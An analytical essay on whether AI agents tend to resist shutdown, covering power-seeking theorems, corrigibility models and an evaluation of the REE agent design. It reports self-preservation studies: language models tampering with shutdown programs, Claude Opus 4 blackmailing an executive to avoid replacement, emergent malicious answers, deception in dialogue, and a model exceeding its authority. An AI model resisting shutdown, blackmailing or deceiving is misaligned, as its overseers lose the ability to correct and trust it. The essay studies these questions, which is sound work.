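Omohundro's claim that survival helps with almost any goal is hard to test without a way to count goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides one. Its agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always follows the policy that earns the most. The paper defines the agent's power as how well it could do from its current state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2, while an agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3, so it has more power.

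A simplified version of their result about shutdown uses our delivery robot. Suppose it can spend the rest of its existence in one of four places. One is a cupboard, where it is switched off and can't leave, and the other three are streets where it can park. Its only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run. We can assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four places in 24 different orders. Six of these give the cupboard the highest reward, so the robot does best by letting its owner switch it off. In the other 18, it does better by staying on.

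Turner and colleagues prove the general result by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes the cupboard best, exchanging the cupboard's reward with that of one street makes the robot do best in that street. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so those that favour shutdown can never be a majority. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the share that favours staying on from at least half of the rearranged reward functions to at least three quarters in Turner and colleagues' toy world. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for the video-game character Pac-Man to die immediately, because staying alive leaves so many other endings open.

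"Power" here means having good options, which is different from having power over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future will tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it. Their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite worlds. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so we shouldn't treat all the rearrangements as equally likely.

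### Would randomly chosen desires favour survival?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random, and asks what she would probably choose. Given any two one-off options, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This includes a choice between resisting shutdown and accepting it, because Sia may care about her actions as well as their outcomes.

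Gallow does find that when choices come in sequence, Sia tends to prefer options that lead to more choices. Suppose ten prizes are offered, one per day, and each day she can take that day's prize or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day.

This bias can work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, up to ten times. She has eleven plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. If each plan is equally likely, she will probably pull the trigger. In the cupboard example, survival coincided with having more options because of how we set up the world.

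Gallow finds better support for Omohundro's claim that agents will protect their goals. Suppose Sia can keep her present desires and choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will make her take the first prize. Keeping her desires leaves two possible outcomes, and changing them leaves one. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three. Such an agent might resist an owner who wanted to correct it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this support, arguing that we can choose the means to our ends rationally without being required to preserve those ends.

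Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three easily confused claims: that power may help an agent achieve many of its goals, that the agent may therefore pursue power, and that it may pursue so much that it permanently disempowers humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting a catastrophe requires the third claim, which the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't prove.

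His best objection adds a place called Dreamland to the robot's world. Dreamland has many harmless states, such as counting sheep, and an agent that enters can move between them but never leave. If we add 97 such states to our three streets, 97% of reward orders will send the robot to Dreamland. If agents behaved like this, designers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If agents wouldn't behave like this, because the Dreamland states are so similar, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and counting states doesn't show that it will avoid shutdown.

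Thorstad also doubts that an agent with decent values could easily have had the rearranged ones. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he didn't get those values by a lucky draw from a list of permutations. But this reassures us about machines only if training reliably gives them decent values. Part of his evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected his suggestion of giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. That shows the model could give the right answer in a conversation, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do when it had a task to finish.

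### Must a rational agent maximise expected utility?

Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to act increasingly like the rational agents in economics textbooks, which maximise expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent itself wants an outcome. People often support this prediction by arguing that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility could be exploited. Suppose a robot prefers charging point A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A swindler can charge it a penny to move from A to C, another to move from C to B, and a third to return to A, so it loses three pence and ends up where it started.

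The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that the theorems people cite don't prove that agents that fail to maximise expected utility can be exploited. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility, but not that an agent that violates one of those conditions will lose anything.

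One of these conditions is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. People often don't meet this condition. A student may have no preference between becoming a nurse and becoming a pilot, and an extra £100 a year for nursing may not change that. If she had been exactly indifferent, the £100 would have made her prefer nursing.

If she follows no rule against it, someone could exploit her by getting her to give up the nursing job with the extra £100 for the pilot's job, then give that up for the nursing job without the £100, leaving her with less than she started with. Thornley points out that she can avoid this loss and keep her preferences incomplete if she never chooses something she likes less than an option she has already turned down.

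Even an agent that maximises expected utility needn't resist shutdown. A robot could assign its highest utility to shutting down when its owner asks. The argument that such an agent would protect itself therefore needs a premise about what the agent values, as well as one about its rationality.

This is why we have to check which agents the premises cover, whether or not we like the conclusion. Someone who doubts that Golden's sixth axiom applies to a machine, because a machine may not find solitude unbearable, should also ask whether Omohundro's chess robot resembles the machine she is considering. That machine may have several goals, have incomplete preferences, or not know that it has an off switch.

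### A duty to stay switched on

In REE, self-preservation is the first responsibility that Golden derives from his axioms, and it doesn't depend on another goal. He regards the agent's drives to keep itself going as a way of carrying out this responsibility.

Gallow and Thorstad therefore offer little reassurance about REE. They doubt that machines in general would come to protect themselves, but Golden wants to build self-protection in. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that well-intentioned people might do this because they want to interact with something more human-like. Golden means well, and he thinks an agent needs to value its own existence before it can value anyone else's.

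His version may also make a robot harder to persuade to accept shutdown than Omohundro's does. A robot whose only goal is that dinners arrive can accept shutdown if another robot will deliver them, but a replacement wouldn't fulfil a robot's duty to continue existing, because the replacement would be a different robot.

Golden also derives the aim of staying correctable, because an agent can never be certain it is right. Suppose the robot has knocked the man over, and its owner reaches for the off switch. If she wants to repair and restart it, both aims give it a reason to comply, because it will continue to exist and work better. If she wants to scrap it, self-preservation gives it a reason to resist. The aim of staying correctable might give it a reason to comply, but Golden's argument for that aim is about correcting mistakes, and a scrapped robot won't learn from its mistakes. If she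 wants to erase its memory and install new goals, it is unclear whether the same agent would survive.

Golden's other aims don't settle the matter. Preserving minds and future options seems to favour leaving the robot on, since its owner could still scrap it later but couldn't bring it back once scrapped. Responsibility for others favours shutdown if the robot is dangerous, but the robot would have to judge that itself, and its owner may want to shut it down because she no longer trusts its judgement.

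Golden gives no rule for which aim takes priority, and the order of the axioms doesn't supply one. Self-preservation comes early because later axioms build on it, but that doesn't mean it should override other aims. Golden also leaves open how love should apply to others who accept the same axioms and conclude "they should end you".

Uncertainty alone can't break the tie, because the owner may be wrong too. The robot needs some reason to think her decision would be better than its own.

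### Deferring to someone who knows more

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell gave such a reason in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which remains the best attempt to derive deference. In their model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

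Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows which case they are in, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone.

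But if she makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in either case, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*. When *e* is 0.2, deferring is worth 4, which is still better than acting immediately. When *e* exceeds 0.4, the robot does better by acting without asking.

The same calculation shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident that its action is good:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
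|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The robot defers only while it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. That seems reasonable if its confidence is justified. But a system may become more confident as it becomes more capable, and its owner may need the off switch most when the system is confident and mistaken.

The normative premise here is that the robot cares only about what is good for the human. If it cared only about winning at chess, her opinion about what was good for her would be irrelevant. Giving the robot a stake in its own survival, as Golden does, also weakens the argument. Suppose it regards being switched off as a loss of *s*. Deferring to someone who never errs is now worth 6 − 0.4*s*, while acting is still worth 2. If *s* is greater than 10, the robot acts and risks doing the harm, because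 it values its own survival more than avoiding that harm. A REE agent that cared enough about others might give its own survival a smaller weight, but Golden's axioms don't determine that weight.

Ryan Carey raised another problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider approach in which a robot learns what a person wants by observing her. Carey gave examples in which the robot has no incentive to obey a shutdown command because its programmers wrongly specified what it thinks people might want.

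For example, suppose a robot's programmers overlooked that pedestrians mind when it squeezes past them. The robot is 99% sure that squeezing past is good, and it thinks its owner presses the wrong button 5% of the time. When she tells it to stop, its confidence should fall only to 84% by the ordinary rules of probability, so it concludes that she has probably made a mistake and keeps going. Carey argued that shutdown should rely on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the program is correct, instead of requiring everything the robot believes about human values to be correct.

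### Wanting to control the button

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show why this is difficult. Agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

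Patience makes the problem worse. Suppose a robot values today's deliveries at 1 and each later day's deliveries at 90% of the day before. All the days after today are worth a total of 9, so the robot would give up as much as 9 in value to prevent a permanent shutdown tonight. At 99%, it would give up as much as 99. Thornley proves a more general trade-off between patience and willingness to leave the shutdown button alone. This is a problem for developers, who want agents that can work patiently on long projects.

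These theorems, like the others, have premises that a designer can try to make false. Thornley proposes giving up completeness. A robot could prefer more deliveries to fewer when comparing futures in which it shuts down at the same time, but have no preference between futures in which it shuts down at different times. It would then try to deliver dinners well for as long as it was on, but would have no reason to give anything up to stay on longer. This design would have a serious flaw if every agent with incomplete preferences were exploitable, so his objection to the coherence arguments matters to engineers too.

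### What trained models have done

Language models have sometimes resisted shutdown in experiments. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models tampered with the shutdown program to finish the problems. Several, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes did so even when explicitly instructed not to interfere. In the most extreme condition, a model did this in 97% of runs.

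The models may have given too much weight to finishing the problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind examined a version of the experiment and argued that its instructions were ambiguous, because the model was supposed to both complete its task and allow the shutdown. When they made it clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting. A model trying to survive for its own sake would have had at least as much reason to resist after the clarification. Schlatter and colleagues also found that resistance varied with how clearly they told the models to allow shutdown.

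An experiment by the AI company Anthropic is harder to explain as confusion about instructions. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to prevent the replacement, so the percentage doesn't measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

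Neither experiment tests Turner and colleagues' theorem, because developers didn't choose these models' goals at random. They trained the models on human writing, which is full of characters who fight for their lives, and then rewarded the models for completing tasks. A model might resist shutdown because it is imitating such characters, because it has learned to finish what it starts, or because it has reasoned like Omohundro's chess robot. Developers have since released newer models, which would need separate tests.

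## Does building the structure in work better than training?

Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle this, which would compare two agents of the same size, trained on the same data, with the derived structure built into only one. There are small experiments on built-in structures, mostly in very simple simulated worlds, and there is a lot of evidence about what trained models do.

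The two methods also overlap, because much of REE consists of neural networks that learn from experience. Golden decides which signals each part receives and which errors it learns from, and the networks learn the rest through training. The practical question is what designers gain by fixing those connections themselves.

### REE's passes and failures

REE's home page lists 15 experiments on the second version of the program, with 6 passes and 7 failures, which leaves two unaccounted for. The *V2 → V3 Transition Roadmap* (2026), which Golden published under the name Latent Fields, gives the result of each experiment and lists nine as failures.

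Four of the six passes showed that REE's parts carry separate signals. Most of the failures were in tests of whether the parts worked as intended. For example, E2 was supposed to distinguish harm the agent had caused from harm it hadn't, but the gap between its scores for the two was −0.004, no better than an untrained network's. In another test, an agent that always committed to its plans suffered exactly as much harm as one that never did. The commit gate, where Golden thinks responsibility begins, worked on its own but didn't change the outcome. He concluded that he hadn't properly connected it to the choice of action.

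By 6 April 2026, Latent Fields' *Roadmap* (2026) counted about 198 experiments: 51 passes, 123 failures, 22 errors and 2 with unknown results. Golden plausibly attributes the failures to aggressive testing of an unfinished program, and he deserves credit for publishing them. But he also designs the tests, sets the pass marks and decides whether a failure counts against his theory or only against his code. He had recently excluded 14 experiments from scoring because he judged that the program couldn't yet test their claims. If he counts passes as support for the theory but blames failures on the code, no result can count against the theory.

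### Predicting harm and owning up to it

Golden's *What if harm avoidance were structural rather than learned?* reports an r² of 0.914 for REE's harm model, meaning that the model accounts for about 91% of the variation in the agent's next harm signal. However, the signal changes slowly. According to REE's note on the model, the correlation between one reading and the next is about 0.9, so a model that used only the last reading, and not the agent's action, could account for about 81% (0.9²). REE's model removes a little over half of the remaining error, which is a real but more modest achievement.

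The same experiment also tested whether the agent could attribute harm to its own actions, and it couldn't. Golden set this failure aside because he hadn't finished connecting the parts. But a model can predict harm well and still be little use for attributing it. A robot beside a bonfire can predict that the next second will be about as hot as this one, and be right whichever way it turns. Golden recognises this problem in Latent Fields' *SD-013*, where he trains the model to make predictions that differ between actions as well as being accurate.

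He then replaced the self-attribution comparator, which subtracts one of E2's predictions from another. It had failed 28 times when Latent Fields' *Self-Attribution Per Reafferent Stream* (2026) retired it, six days after *Deriving Ethical Agency from Necessary Comparators* called it minimal. An early test of the third version had passed, but no test had passed since he moved the calculation to a separate harm signal.

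The new comparator makes one prediction, for the action the agent took, and compares it with what happened. The agent probably caused the event if the prediction was nearly right, and something else probably did if it was badly wrong. Golden bases this on research into how people distinguish their own touch from someone else's.

But the new comparator measures how much an outcome surprises the robot, which doesn't settle whether the robot caused it. Suppose the delivery robot expects to squeeze past the man without trouble, and its wheel cracks. The large surprise points to an outside cause, although the wheel would have been fine if the robot had stopped. Now suppose the robot correctly predicts that a hailstorm will dent its lid. The small surprise points to the robot as the cause, although the hail made the dent. Golden allows for context to correct such mistakes, but he had not tested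 the new design when he described it.

Replacing the comparator is hard to reconcile with the claim that the six comparisons leave little room to vary the design. If the new comparator is good enough, the old one was never necessary, but if only the old one can answer "would it have happened without me?", REE has lost a part that Golden considered essential. By 15 June, Latent Fields' *REE-v3 Closure Dashboard* (2026) rated the third version 78.3% complete and the plan for self-attribution 32% complete. These figures measure progress through a list of tasks, not how many of REE's claims are true.

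Another result looks like a strength in one document and a weakness in another. Golden writes on LessWrong that REE's harm signal and its picture of the world share no information (r² = 0), and he expects this separation to protect harm evaluation from the agent's goals. In his note on the harm model, he uses the same result to explain why an earlier design couldn't work: the agent couldn't calculate harm from its picture of the world. The robot doesn't need that calculation for its own wheel, which has a damage sensor. But the pedestrian's wrist has no sensor, so the robot would have to work out from what it sees that he is hurt.

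### An agent without a commit gate

On 3 April 2026, Golden reported that a stripped-down REE had passed a test on a 10-by-10 grid with changing hazards. He had switched off the commitment machinery, the representation of goals and the part that evaluates future benefits. The agent kept E1, E2, the hippocampal module, a simple go/no-go choice, and raw signals of harm and reward. Latent Fields' *Documentation Refactoring Changelog* (2026) gives harm ratios of 0.29, 0.39 and 0.32 from three random starting points, where lower is better and the pass mark was 0.65. The agent also collected about 4.5 times as much reward as one acting at random.

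If the missing parts were necessary for avoiding harm, this agent should have done badly. Golden can reply that they are necessary for ethical agency, which requires more than avoiding harm. He compares the stripped-down agent to a zebrafish larva less than a week old, which nobody would hold responsible for its actions. He also acknowledges that the test didn't cover deliberation or commitment. But this reply makes the parts necessary by definition. To show that they are necessary for performance, he would need a task that the full agent does well and the stripped-down one can't.

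The comparison with random behaviour is also weak evidence on whether structure beats training. An ordinary learning agent, given the same harm signal and practice, might have collected 4.5 times as much reward as a random one, or more.

All these results come from Golden's own tests of an agent alone in its world. The comparator for other people's harm remains untested. He plans to test it in the fourth version, along with his claim about caregiving. In his first paper, he intends to claim only that REE's separate parts can produce an agent that attributes harm, avoids it and pursues goals.

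### Can mortality teach an agent to care?

Other researchers hope that concern for others will follow from having a body that can be damaged. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) start from two conditions in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. The first is that an agent is part of the world it acts on, so the world can damage its sensors, its limbs and even its way of choosing. The second is that the agent will drift towards a state it can't recover from unless it keeps working to prevent this. They argue that such an agent needs a drive to maintain itself, and that over a long life it can best do this by keeping its options open.

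They measure options by empowerment, the amount of influence an agent's actions have over its future. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, writes it as

empowerment = H(S) − H(S | A),

at its maximum over the ways the agent could choose its actions. H(S) is how uncertain the agent's future state is, and H(S | A) is how uncertain it remains once we know the action. Suppose a robot can reliably drive to any of four streets. If it picks one at random, its destination is uncertain by 2 bits, and knowing its choice removes all the uncertainty, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If its steering fails and it ends up in a random street whatever it does, its empowerment is zero. It is also zero if somebody scraps it.

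In this argument, other agents can also increase the robot's empowerment. If a neighbour can open a gate to four more streets, the robot can reach eight and has 3 bits of empowerment, so it has a reason to keep the neighbour able to open gates. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent may come to treat others as part of itself when it can rely on and coordinate with them. They think this could eventually become care.

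People often grow fond of those they depend on, but a cyclist also depends on her bicycle and looks after it, and she will sell it when she finds a better one. The man with the walking stick opens no gates for the robot, which might have more options if he weren't on the pavement. Reliability is an especially awkward basis for care, because the people who need the most care are often the least reliable. A baby can't coordinate with anyone, and someone with dementia may act differently each time.

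Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect a mortal agent to be cautious about anything it can't undo, which would be valuable in a powerful machine. But this caution would protect people only if the agent gave weight to their irreversible losses as well as its own. The researchers accept that an agent that wants to survive might resist being switched off, but suggest that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous.

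They ran no experiments of their own, but they cite a simulation of an agent and its pet, in which the agent tries to experience as wide a variety of states and actions as possible. When the agent's representation includes the pet's states, the agent gives up some of its own freedom to let the pet move around more. They say this happens without an explicit objective about others. But somebody gave the agent a stake in the pet's movements by making the pet's states add to the variety it seeks. The agent may still not care how the pet feels, since a pet running away in fear also moves around a lot.

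### Feeling another agent's hunger

The most direct test of this idea is Yoshida and Man's *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). They trained simulated agents rewarded only for keeping their own internal state near a target, as a body does with its temperature. In one experiment, modeled on a study of capuchin monkeys, a "Possessor" has food and a "Partner" behind a mesh has none. The Possessor can eat the food or pass it to the Partner. Each agent is either well fed or hungry, and a well-fed agent that doesn't eat has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step.

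The reward is proportional to the fall in the Possessor's drive, a number that is about 0.05 when it is well fed and 3.0 when it is hungry. In some conditions, Yoshida and Man coupled the two agents by changing the drive to

drive = Possessor's drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive.

Suppose the Possessor is well fed and the Partner is hungry. Considering only the next step, passing the food gives the Possessor a 10% chance of losing 2.94, an average loss of 0.29. It gets nothing in return unless the two are coupled, in which case feeding the Partner gains it half of 2.94, or 1.47, so it is better off sharing. In this one-step calculation, any weight on the Partner's drive above 0.1 would be enough to favor sharing.

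Yoshida and Man compared four versions with the same basic network, training each 20 times. Uncoupled Possessors rarely shared food, whether or not they could see when the Partner was hungry. Coupled Possessors kept both agents going for long periods. Those that couldn't see the Partner's state passed food often, to be safe, while those that could passed it mostly when the Partner needed it. The same pattern appeared in two larger worlds, including one where either agent could have an accident and be unable to move until the other fed it. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reached the same conclusion.

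This is the best experimental evidence that knowing about a need and caring about it are separate. It is also a problem for REE's claim that care emerges, without any moral objective, when an agent represents others as being like itself. Yoshida and Man's results suggest that the robot won't help the man just because it uses its own machinery to work out that he is hurt. The robot may help him if a designer also connects his harm to the signal it learns from and gives that connection enough weight, as Yoshida and Man did with a weight of 0.5.

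The experiment doesn't rule out Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument that an agent will look after others because it needs them. A run ended if either agent stayed hungry for ten steps, but the Possessor earned reward only when its drive fell. By that formula, a well-fed Possessor lost nothing when the run ended, so it had no selfish reason to keep the Partner alive. An agent that valued its own future might have learned to share, though only for as long as it needed the Partner.

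Yoshida and Man also tested whether agents could learn to recognise hunger from outward signs. The same rule turned each agent's state into an expression, represented by five numbers. The Possessor learned to read its own expressions and then applied what it had learned to the Partner. Coupled agents learned to help this way, without direct access to the other's state. This is close to what Golden wants REE to do, but it depends on both agents expressing hunger in the same way. A robot that doesn't wince, for example, couldn't learn what a wince means from its own expressions.

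Kiefer, one of Christov-Moore's co-authors, doubts that simulated agents like these have real motives. He thinks giving a machine bodily needs as a cost function is "half the story". He argues that in living things, the physical processes that keep the body going also do the thinking, whereas a digital program runs on hardware designed to suppress its own fluctuations. He expects agents without real motives to cheat, like a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and switches off its camera. But living things cheat too, as when people take painkillers to keep running on an injured knee. And if a robot reliably stops for pedestrians, it matters less to them whether its motives are real.

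### Bringing self and other closer

Language models have no hunger that could be linked to another agent's, but researchers can change how similarly the models represent themselves and others. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) does this through training. The training prompts, none of which tell the model to be honest, come in pairs that are alike except that one is about the model and the other is about someone else. Training adjusts the model to reduce the difference in its internal activity between the two prompts.

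The main test is a story in which a burglar asks the model which of two rooms to search. One contains something expensive, and pointing him to the other counts as deception. Each of three models went through the training five times, with 250 test examples each time. Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in the smallest model, and from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7% in the two larger ones.

These are large effects from about an hour of training, but they are hard to interpret. In this story, the honest answer helps a burglar. A model might give that answer out of confusion instead of honesty, because the training has blurred the difference between "where should he look?" and "where would I look?", and anyone who wanted the expensive object would look in the room that has it. A model that cared about the man on the pavement would need to remember that he can't see the robot, even though the robot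 can see him.

Developers can also train against deception directly. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes training that rewards models for being less deceptive over whole conversations, and reports 77.6% less deception than in other instruction-tuned models. The two papers used different tests, so we can't tell which method works better. The second also compares ways of measuring deception. Counting false statements had a correlation of 0.609 with people's ratings, compared with 0.788 for measuring how wrong the listener's beliefs ended up. A model can mislead someone without saying anything false, so a training method that reduced only false statements might look more effective than it was.

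Self-other overlap is a form of training, but it targets the model's internal representations instead of its answers. A designer who thinks an ethical agent should represent others as it represents itself could train an existing model to do so, without building a new kind of agent.

### What training produces without being asked

Trained networks also acquire structure that nobody specified. For example, the soup-making agents mentioned earlier learned to track how fast their partners worked. In July 2026, Anthropic published a paper that presents a global workspace as another case. The term comes from a theory of the human mind in which many specialised processes share information by making it available to all the others. If training can produce something like that, designers may not have to build in every general-purpose mechanism an agent needs.

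Training can also affect something more like character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without warning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were malicious, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they wanted the flawed code for a security class, although the code was the same.

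So the model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would slip flawed code to a user. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns inside such models that corresponded to characters, including a "toxic" one that strongly influenced the bad behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the damage. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a related method to study deception, training the Qwen3-32B model on unethical choices without instructing it to deceive. Three separate training runs produced models that behaved almost identically, which suggests such changes are at least repeatable.

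These findings support both sides. They suggest that a trained model can already contain something general that links one kind of harm to another, and that a little training can strengthen or reverse it. Adding a separate harm component might therefore duplicate what the model already has. But nobody predicted from the training data that the flawed code in it would affect a model's statements about enslaving people, and this kind of unpredictability is Golden's main complaint about training.

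The record of 2026 is also mixed. In August, researchers reported that automated AI researchers had mitigated ten target failures in trained models. This is encouraging because it suggests that machines could help with repairs. But researchers can target a failure only after somebody has noticed it, and the hope is that deriving an agent's structure will deal with failures nobody has noticed yet.

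In September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Training had failed to make it safe enough to release, although OpenAI found the problem in testing. It isn't obvious that one of REE's comparators would have helped. To stay within its authority, an agent has to know what it may do and give that enough weight. An agent could be very good at predicting harm without doing either.

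### If an agent needs it, why build it in?

A designer needs to build in a capacity derived from axioms only if an agent can be competent without it. Otherwise, training the agent to be competent will produce the capacity anyway. But if competence doesn't require the capacity, training may not keep it working, so after adding it, the designer has to show that it governs what the agent does.

The first half of the dilemma is weak because a capacity that an agent will eventually learn may still be worth building in. The agent can do a lot of harm while it is learning. For example, a robot might knock people over before it learns about walking sticks. The theorems on competence also guarantee little about rare events, such as a bolt that snaps once in a thousand turns. A learned capacity might also be scattered through the network, where no inspector can find it.

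In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding into machines, and keep losing to simpler methods that learn from more data with more computing power. In image recognition, for example, the best networks for years had a built-in rule that an object looks the same wherever it is in the picture. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested networks with much less of this structure. These did slightly worse than the older kind when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on up to 300 million.

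But the same example suggests that built-in structure might be worthwhile where data is scarce. Companies can collect 300 million photographs, but it would be wrong to let serious accidents happen in order to gather that much data on them. If a robot has to behave well in situations it has hardly ever met, a sound assumption about harm could help it more than a sound assumption about pictures. But if its designer got the assumption wrong, a robot with little data on accidents would also have trouble discovering the mistake.

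The second half of the dilemma is harder to avoid. The commit gate in REE's second version made no difference to how much harm occurred. Training can also undermine a built-in part. Even if a robot's harm component can't learn to suppress its own signal, the parts that supply its predictions may learn to predict fewer falls when the owner rewards the robot for being on time. Golden tries to prevent this by giving each part its own errors to learn from, so that pressure to meet a goal doesn't reach the harm signal. This is sensible, but he hasn't yet shown that it works under such pressure.

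### What a fair comparison would measure

Yoshida and Man's experiment is a good model for a fair comparison, because their agents shared the same basic network and training method and differed mainly in what they could observe and whose needs counted. A test of REE would likewise have to compare it with an ordinary agent that lacks the structure but gets everything else, including the same harm signal, practice and computing power. Otherwise REE might win only because it was told which events were harmful. A third agent could have extra parts of the same size with no assigned job, to check whether a bigger network alone would help.

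Someone other than the designers should then choose situations that none of the agents has met, and count injuries to other people as well as damage to the agents. The agents should have a job to do, since a robot that never leaves the depot won't hurt anyone. Asking them for moral opinions wouldn't be enough, because a robot could agree that knocking people over is wrong and still not notice someone's walking stick. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that current tests of language models' moral competence focus mainly on whether the models' judgements match people's, and may miss abilities the models need in real use.

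The comparison would also need far more trials than REE's three random starting points. Suppose one robot injures somebody in 1 of every 1,000 deliveries and another in 1 of every 2,000. Each robot would have to make about 47,000 deliveries to give the comparison an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. Most of these deliveries would have to be simulated, so the result would depend on whether simulated people fall over the way real people do.

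Researchers should also interfere with the built-in part. Raising its estimate of harm while the street stays the same should make the robot slow down or stop, and switching the part off should make the robot worse at avoiding harm to others. If neither change has any effect, the robot's good behaviour comes from something else. Researchers should repeat both tests after further training, in case the robot has learned to bypass the part.

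Such a test could check a prediction from Golden's post on LessWrong. He expects an agent with separate harm and goal signals to resist pressure from its goals better than one with a single reward, though he isn't sure. Researchers could gradually raise both robots' reward for punctuality and record how high it gets before each starts squeezing past people.
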